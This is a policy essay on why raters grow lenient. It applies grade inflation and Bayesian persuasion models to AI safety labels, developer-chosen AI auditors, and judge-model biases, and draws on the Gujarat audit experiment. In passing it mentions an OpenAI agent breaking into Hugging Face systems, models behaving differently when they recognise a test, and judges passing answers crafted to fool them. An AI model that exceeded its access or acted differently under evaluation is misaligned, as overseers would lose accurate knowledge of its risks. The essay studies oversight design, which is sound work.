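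That hurts the good students, and Chan and colleagues assume that the university cares more about them than about the others, perhaps because they will be its most generous donors. If it gives their pay three times the weight, the chance that it inflates in a weak year is

odds of a strong year × (good students in a strong year ÷ good students in a weak year) ÷ (weight − 1)

= ½ × (60 ÷ 30) ÷ (3 − 1) = ½

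An employer who sees 60 A's therefore knows the year is as likely to be weak as strong. On average, 45 of the 60 students are good, so an A is worth $87,500. When the university inflates grades, each of its 30 good students loses $12,500 and each of 30 mediocre students gains $37,500. With triple weight on the good students, the total loss equals the total gain, so the university has no reason to change how often it inflates.

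The university would be better off if it could prove that it graded honestly. In strong years, 60 students deserve their A's, but employers still pay them only $87,500.

Leniency spreads when the quality of students at different universities is linked, for example because a weak job market sends more able people to college everywhere. Employers who see many A's at two universities are then more willing to believe it was a strong year. If one university becomes more lenient, the other's A's look more plausible, so the other inflates its grades more too, which makes the first's A's more plausible. Employers also become more suspicious, but that effect is smaller in the model. A change at one university can therefore set off a series of increases that looks like a long-term trend.

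In the model, more competition can lead each university to inflate grades less, because employers who can compare many universities are harder to fool. If student quality at different universities is unrelated, leniency doesn't spread between them. Grades start rising in the model only after some outside change, such as universities caring more about how their weaker students do in the job market.

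### When vague grades pay

A university can also gain by revealing less about its students, without misleading anyone. *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2010) gives an example in which employers know the spread of ability at each university but rely on grades to tell its students apart. Abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at half of universities, and from 0 to 50 at the rest. Jobs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in desirability, and the students who seem most able get the most desirable jobs.

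A student with an ability of 50 is ahead of three-quarters of all students and gets a job rated 75. If one of the better universities publishes accurate grades, its students get jobs with an average rating of 62.5. If it publishes no grades, employers assume every student there has an ability of 50, and all of them get jobs rated 75. The best student's job is then rated 25 points lower than it would be with accurate grades, while the worst student's is rated 75 points higher.

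The number of good jobs hasn't changed, so students at other universities lose out. Vague grades help a university in this case because able students are scarce, so even a middling student can get a good job. Where able students are plentiful, hiding who they are can lower a university's average.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz cite Stanford's business school, which graded students on a curve but had a long-standing norm against showing the grades to employers. A university can also hide information from employers by letting teachers grade inconsistently, as in the microeconomics course. But neither method requires high grades, and giving everyone a C would hide just as much. Ostrovsky and Schwarz's model explains why a university might tolerate compression, but Chan and colleagues' model better explains why grades bunch at the top.

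Boleslavsky and Cotton argue on VoxEU, an economics site, for allowing some grade inflation. They say universities that are free to grade strategically have more reason to invest in teaching, so employers may end up better off even with less informative grades. Their result is theoretical, and Harvard is not an encouraging example. Several students there told Claybaugh that they had sat final exams they could have aced on the first day of class.

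### A "safe" label that is right half the time

The same logic applies to a rater that wants users to accept as many AI systems as possible. Suppose 30 of 100 systems are safe, and users will accept a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. They reject all 100 if there are no labels and accept the 30 safe ones if the labels are accurate.

The rater can do better with a test that passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 systems labeled safe are then unsafe, but users still accept them all because the label is right just often enough. The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor gets a judge to convict 60% of defendants even though both know that only 30% are guilty.

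The most systems the rater can label safe is 30 divided by the accuracy that users demand:

| Accuracy users demand | Systems labelled safe | Unsafe systems among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 |

At 50%, the label is worthless to users because they make 30 mistakes with or without it. They would reject every system if there were no label, including the 30 safe ones, and with the label they accept 60 systems, 30 of which are unsafe.

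The spread of the labels would not reveal the rater's inflation. By the formula in the first worked example, the rater's 60–40 split can carry up to 0.97 bits, compared with 0.88 for the accurate 30–70 split. But the rater's labels carry only 0.28 bits about which systems are safe, while accurate labels carry the full 0.88.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the rater chooses its test openly and reports the results honestly, and that users know what share of systems is safe. Real users seldom know that share. If they believed that half of all systems were safe, they would think the label was right 70% of the time. Checking the rater's rejections wouldn't correct them, because all 40 systems that failed the test are unsafe.

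## Which pressures act on those who rate AI?

AI developers are starting to hire the people who will judge them. Until now, most of the best-known ratings have come from outsiders whom no developer chose or paid. But in September 2026 six large companies promised the White House they would bring in external auditors, and some lawmakers want a licensed profession to do similar work.

S&P's credit ratings rose slightly once borrowers paid for them, and AI auditors will have the same reason to please their clients. AI audits are too new to show whether auditors will do so. The evidence is better for distortion at an earlier stage, when developers choose which results a rater sees.

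### An auditor by 31 December

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI), Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no way to enforce it has been announced.

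The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The board committee sees the findings, but none of the four layers requires the company to show them to customers or the government. A good report brings no legal protection, but it could reassure investors, as well as a president who would rather let the industry police itself.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. The minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies can choose their auditors before they settle what the auditors will check. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan,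 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The first board reviews may therefore take place without any audit findings.

It is also unclear how much a good report would mean. Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls work, but controls can work while enforcing a low standard. The signatories plan to develop shared standards, but they will be writing the rules for their own audits.

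The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. The evaluator might also have helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

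Another commentary by an auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. This could happen even if no developer wants a lenient auditor. A shorter audit costs less and finds fewer faults, so a developer that accepts the lowest quote will tend to get a more favorable result.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

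The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make outside checks compulsory. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets out two levels. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

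The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, such as the risk of contributing to 50 deaths in a single incident. Two honest experts could disagree widely about that balance. A developer that can guess their views in advance could choose the more favourable expert without asking anyone to relax a rule.

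Developers would choose and pay both their yearly auditors and their IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar audit fees that depend on the result. The bill has no matching provision for IVO fees and leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. Even with a fixed fee, an IVO would still want the developer to hire it again.

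The result would be harder to hide than under the accord. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would have to justify each redaction, and officials could ask for a review of any that seemed too broad.

A good report would not protect the developer from lawsuits, but the IVO would have legal protection. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The main threat to a lenient IVO would therefore be losing its licence.

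The licensing rules are better designed than that immunity might suggest. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report faults, but they might respond by listing every conceivable concern about every model. Such reports would be no more useful than uniform praise for telling safe systems from dangerous ones.

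LegiScan still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Certificates that help in court

California's SB 813 would have offered developers a much larger reward for passing an assessment. Those that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general would have been shielded from liability for harm. The bill failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a weaker version in the spring as part of a broad AI law. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations for a multi-year pilot, and their certificates would help companies in court without protecting them completely. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes both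 measures and adds that developers would typically choose and pay the verifier under such plans.

| | Who chooses and pays the rater | Who sees the result | Legal protection for a developer that passes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | None | Signed in September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The government, and the public with redactions | None | In committee in September 2026 |
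| California's SB 813 | The developer | A court, if the developer relies on the certificate | A shield from liability | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | A court, if the developer relies on the certificate | Some help, but no full shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |

Legal protection changes what a developer wants from a rater, much as capital rules changed what insurers wanted from credit ratings. For example, a certificate that removes a hypothetical 2% chance of a $5 billion judgment is worth $100 million to a developer, even if no customer reads it. One that only halves that chance is worth $50 million. Connecticut's version gives developers less reason to look for an easy pass, but also less reason to apply at all.

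The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. An auditor can apply a test strictly and still mislead people if the test leaves out what matters most.

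### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of IVOs argue that officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance go out of date. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets" in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues for a similar system of "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

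In this view, competition keeps the methods current. A verifier that invents a better test can use it at once, while an agency might need a year to change a rule. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing a single testing method into law, and for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice. Private bodies may also recruit specialists more easily than a government department with fixed pay scales.

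These are good arguments for letting private experts do the testing, but the developer does not have to choose the expert. A verifier would know just as much, and could update its methods just as quickly, if someone else chose it.

### Will developers choose the lenient ones?

Policy Gradients, which supports the FRONTIER Act, says each very large developer retains a licensed IVO "of its choice". An essay in AI Frontiers calls this the central flaw, because a developer wants a certificate quickly and with few conditions, and an IVO that keeps demanding expensive changes may lose the contract. The essay favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judging the risk has its own money at stake.

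IVOs might compete on leniency more than credit rating agencies did because they would have far fewer clients. Thousands of companies and governments sell bonds, but probably fewer than ten developers would meet the bill's thresholds that make using an IVO compulsory. An IVO with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, while Moody's would lose a much smaller share if one bond issuer left.

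The threat of losing a licence may outweigh this, but only if the government is likely to notice poor work. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million from a contract that it can keep only by overlooking a serious fault, and its licence is worth $100 million in future profit. Under the credit-market inequality, it gains from overlooking the fault if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Catastrophes are rare, so a government that waits for one would expose very few lenient IVOs.

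The bill includes ways to expose them sooner. The government could order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, although the bill does not require a different IVO to do it. Congress would also receive a yearly report on how independent the IVOs are. How much these powers deter leniency would depend on how often officials use them.

If every developer had to use the same rater, that rater would face no competition and developers could not shop around. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. But if the developers also funded and governed the body, they could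 loosen the standard for everyone at once, with no stricter rater to make the change visible.

All of this concerns incentives, since nobody yet has data on AI audits comparable to the data on credit ratings.

### What an auditor isn't allowed to see

A rater with no wish to please can still be too generous because it can't find the faults. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes black-box access, where an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers, as the weakest arrangement. With white-box access, the auditor can also study the model's internal workings and retrain it, which may bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding evidence, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results.

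As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote, most voluntary audits of leading private models were black-box. A developer that knows the questions can also correct the model's answers to them without removing the underlying fault. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten systems have serious faults. An auditor with full access finds faults in eight of the systems, and an auditor who can only ask questions finds faults in four. If each passes every system in which it finds nothing, the first passes two faulty systems and the second passes six, although both are equally honest.

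Better access usually requires the developer's cooperation, which gives the developer leverage over the auditor. Evaluators who work by invitation may worry that a harsh report will end their access. This fear is reasonable, but its effect on reports is hard to document because evaluators who soften a finding have no reason to disclose it. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this leverage by legally requiring developers to provide access, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would also have to report any important limit on what it saw.

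Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

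Auditors interviewed in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were sceptical of the plan to place auditors inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But auditors who work in the office will find it harder to criticise the staff they join for Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, whatever the stated rule.

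Bol's findings on managers suggest that embedding an evaluator in a company could either reduce or increase leniency, since it makes information easier to gather but also creates the close relationships associated with leniency. Evaluators who move to a different company every few months might keep much of the benefit, though they would have to learn how each new company works.

### A small circle of experts

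Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build these models. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since it can't properly check work that none of its members understands. Such a team is hard to assemble, especially when developers are trying to hire the same people.

Those who rate AI can have close ties to the companies that develop it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left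 to work at METR. METR says that it takes no money from leading AI developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended.

Owning shares in an AI company is a more direct conflict of interest than friendship or marriage. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an evaluator who used to work for one may still own some. If the shares are worth $2 million and a critical report would lower the price by 5%, publishing it would cost the evaluator $100,000. The FRONTIER Act would make yearly auditors disclose the conflicts of everyone on the audit team. An IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that the organisation has no conflicts, under a definition the Commerce Department has not yet written. Requiring evaluators to sell their shares would be simpler, but it might further shrink the pool of evaluators.

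Personal ties need not make a rater lenient. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. If those links bias a rating, they would more likely make it too harsh. A former employee may know where a company hides its weak points. METR's connections are well documented, but there is no public evidence that they changed its findings.

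### Government testers and their superiors

A government laboratory earns no fees from developers and doesn't need to win their next contract, but it depends on politicians for its budget and its leaders' jobs. In November 2026 the Associated Press found that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent, and PBS News, which carried the story as *AP sources* (2026), noted that the arrangement raised concerns about that.

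An administration that promotes American AI might want good results for American models and poor ones for Chinese models. It might also want bad results for a company whose leaders have annoyed it. Acting on any of these preferences would distort the ratings, but only favoring American models would inflate them. The reporting arrangement gives the administration a way to apply such pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a test result.

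Licensing private verifiers would still leave room for political pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official who grants and revokes IVO licences. Expert panels would advise on those decisions, but an administration could still be slow to punish a lenient verifier that friendly companies liked, or quick to find fault with a strict one.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

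A rater also depends on employees willing to tell it about problems. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that month, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and that its investigation concluded they had broken policies on handling sensitive information.

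The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

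Outsiders can't settle which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, including details that could help somebody misuse a model. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, because most employees won't know which disclosures broke the rules. If they hold back, they are more likely to hold back bad news than good. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and its employees. So far the case is evidence of a dispute about access, and nobody has shown that it changed any of METR's conclusions.

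### The scores that developers leave out

The clearest results on selective publication come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. The ranking measures how much people like a model's answers rather than how safe the model is, but developers could also use selective publication to improve a safety score.

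In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Like rating shopping, this practice inflates the published score even if every vote is honest. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which received scores far enough apart that other models ranked between them.

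The site's operators replied that the study contained errors and that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer. They argued that a developer that submits fewer versions has not been treated unfairly. This is a stronger defense of the ratings' fairness to companies than of their accuracy. If every developer published its best score out of 27, the order might be roughly right, but the scores would all be too high.

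Part of the advantage should also fade, because a score that was high by luck will drift down as people cast new votes on the released model. An advantage that comes from tuning a model to voters' tastes will last unless the developer releases a different version, as Meta did with Llama 4. Meta advertised second place for an experimental version that it had optimised for conversation, but TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the downloadable version ranked 32nd. The high rank was accurate for the experimental version, but a user who relied on it to choose the public version would have been badly misled.

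The same kind of selection can affect safety ratings wherever a rater relies on published results. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers did most evaluations of private models themselves and disclosed the methods and results selectively. Commercial habits may also contribute, since some AI testing grew out of efforts to advertise new models. Eric Syphard, who leads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and omit measures such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

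A rater can limit the damage by running its own tests on the version that customers use. It could also ask developers to register each test before they see the result, so that a missing score would be noticeable. Neither step would help with evidence that only the developer can produce, such as records of how its staff use a model before release.

### When companies assess their own risks

Some developers now publish reports on the risks from their models, and outside raters such as the Future of Life Institute treat these reports as truthful. If the reports are too optimistic, even a strict rater will give too high a grade.

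In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. In a separate assessment based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix problems before the next model.

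Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In August, Anthropic may have been cautious about an uncertain measurement instead of trying to look safer. One report can't show whether developers usually err in their own favour, and this error was visible only because Anthropic was willing to share internal data.

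METR was free to publish a conclusion that Anthropic might not have liked, so the arrangement passed a real test of independence. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is serious and may be correct, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement much as they once had to trust Anthropic's. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal reviews, but that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to.

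### Lenient machines

Raters often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them quickly enough. An AI grader has no financial interest in the scores, but it can have biases that raise them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own text above text by others, even when human readers judged the quality to be equal. Models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. A rater that uses one company's model as the judge may therefore unintentionally give that company an advantage.

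In safety tests, passing a harmful answer is a more worrying mistake than flagging a safe one. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges, which are models that classify answers as safe or harmful. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Some judges passed every harmful answer that was deliberately written to fool them.

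Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are harmful, and the judge misses 10% of those. It catches 36, so the reported failure rate is 3.6%. The developer then releases a new version that writes in a different style but is just as dangerous. If the judge now misses 34%, it catches about 26 harmful answers, and the reported rate falls to 2.6%. The rating has improved by more than a quarter, possibly without any rule-breaking by the model, the developer or the rater. Replacing the judge can shift scores in the same way, so comparing results from different years is risky unless the rater has regraded some of the old answers.

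Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a perfect judge could be grading unusually good behaviour.

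## Can audits keep ratings honest?

An audit is itself a rating, and an auditor who needs the client's next contract has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how to remove that reason. It reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose, paid and checked factories' auditors.

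### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

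But the factory chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time). Proper measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator ignored the results.

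To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places, in second inspections they called back-checks. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, the engineers found 59% of factories above the limit and only 19% just below it.

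Auditors had also missed some very clean factories, probably because it was cheaper to write down a number just inside the limit than to measure. Because the reports were compressed as well as inflated, a regulator could not have used them to pick out the worst polluters or the best performers.

### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

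Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges' licences did not allow them to compete for these audits.

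In the second year, the researchers also began to pay auditors for accuracy, measured by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000, so the total bill did not rise.

### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old system, the share of readings within the legal limit, across all pollutants, was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the back-checks. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still putting 39% of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

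Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported more violations at factories where the researchers had assigned it than at factories that had hired it. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those factories had long records of violations and other samples from them were also very high.

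The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts and many were still over the limit afterwards. These factories also faced the greatest risk of punishment after an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to lead to punishment. An AI audit that only the developer's own board reads, as the White House accord allows, may have less effect even if it is accurate.

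By the researchers' tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution.

### Which of the changes worked?

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A factory that can choose its auditor will still look for a lenient one, even if the fee comes from a pool. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may still invent the readings.

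Payment for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Pollution readings in the assigned auditors' reports had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses began. Readings in reports from the other factories barely changed. This suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers began to check factories under the old system too, and auditors who had recently had one of these checks reported more accurately at other factories under that system.

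Car emissions tests in New York State give a rough idea of what happens when auditors are chosen by those they audit rather than assigned. The state fixes the price of a test and inspects the private garages that carry it out, but drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars.

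A test cost only $11 to $27, but the same driver might spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. Each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this is equivalent to turning slightly more than one in every hundred failures into a pass. New garages, which had few regular customers to rely on, were especially lenient when they had competitors nearby.

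The study was observational, and areas with many garages might have had cleaner cars. But Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the area. They also looked at garages that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a telephone company. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby.

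A fixed price and government inspections were therefore not enough to stop leniency when customers could go elsewhere. More frequent inspections might have worked better. New York carried out nearly 7,000 inspections in 2010, about one for every 1,000 tests, while the Gujarat engineers checked one reading in five.

### Assigning auditors to a handful of developers

Under the White House accord and the bills for independent verification organisations, AI developers would choose their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. It would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and remove those who did it badly. Such a body could also choose each developer's auditor, as long as developers did not control its board.

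Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on specialised safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. If there were five qualified audit firms and two had a conflict of interest with a developer, the draw would be between the other three, and the developer would probably know people at all of them. Random assignment would still help, because an auditor's next contract would no longer depend on pleasing the developer it is auditing.

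A developer would need a good reason to reject an auditor. If each developer could reject one without explanation, they might all reject the strictest firm, which would then have no work. Auditors would also have to be barred from selling other services to the developers they audit, or a lenient audit could earn them a consulting contract.

In Gujarat, an engineer could measure a factory's smoke on a first visit, but an AI auditor has to learn how a company trains, tests and releases its models, which may take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors in complicated industries for longer than a year. A three-year term with no renewal would give an AI auditor time to learn without having to worry about reappointment.

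Funding a central pool to pay auditors would be the easy part. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the most thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year. A $5 million contribution would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer that brings in $5 billion. Their paper doesn't recommend a particular way to pay auditors, but it suggests several that would avoid direct payment by the developer, including an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator.

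Governments could also do some of the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audits in nine industries and finds that public bodies tend to be more involved where risks are severe and a few companies dominate. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence themselves. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those requiring access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could review management and security, and run tests that only require asking the model questions. The study describes who does the work in each industry, but doesn't measure whose audits are better. It estimates that a government auditor in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff.

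### What would a back-check of an AI audit repeat?

A second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, with the same settings, and compare the results. It could also interview some of the same staff and confirm that customers are using the model that the auditor tested. Comparisons should be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions may be quite different ten days later.

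Results will still vary by chance because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the auditor reports that 2% of 1,000 answers were unsafe, and the second team finds 4% in another 1,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. If each had checked only 100 answers, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

Because there are few developers, it is important to check part of every audit. If six developers are each audited once a year and a second team repeats one audit in five, it will repeat about one a year, which is too few to learn which auditors are reliable. It would be better for the second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests in each audit. An auditor who falsifies one result would then have a 20% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies ten would have an 89% chance.

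Having a second team rerun an auditor's tests on a model would show whether the auditor reported the results accurately, but not whether the tests were any good. If the tests were too easy, both teams would pass the model. The second team should therefore be free to add some tests of its own.

The second team would also need at least as much access as the original auditor. If the auditor's conclusion rests on a model's internal workings, a team that can only ask the model questions can't confirm it. The developer would have to keep the tested version, its safety filters and the records of the first audit. The developer shouldn't see the test questions, since it could train the next model to answer them. Surprise audits are harder to arrange than surprise factory inspections, because a developer can recognise an evaluator's account and its unusual questions. The second team could run some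 of its tests through ordinary customer accounts.

The hardest problem may be finding a second team with no reason to overlook the first team's mistakes. Two firms that take turns checking each other could both benefit from finding nothing wrong. A government institute might be better because it doesn't compete for audit contracts, and Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a period longer than their two-year experiment.

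### How much a clean report should reassure

Customers often can't tell how hard an auditor looked for faults. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

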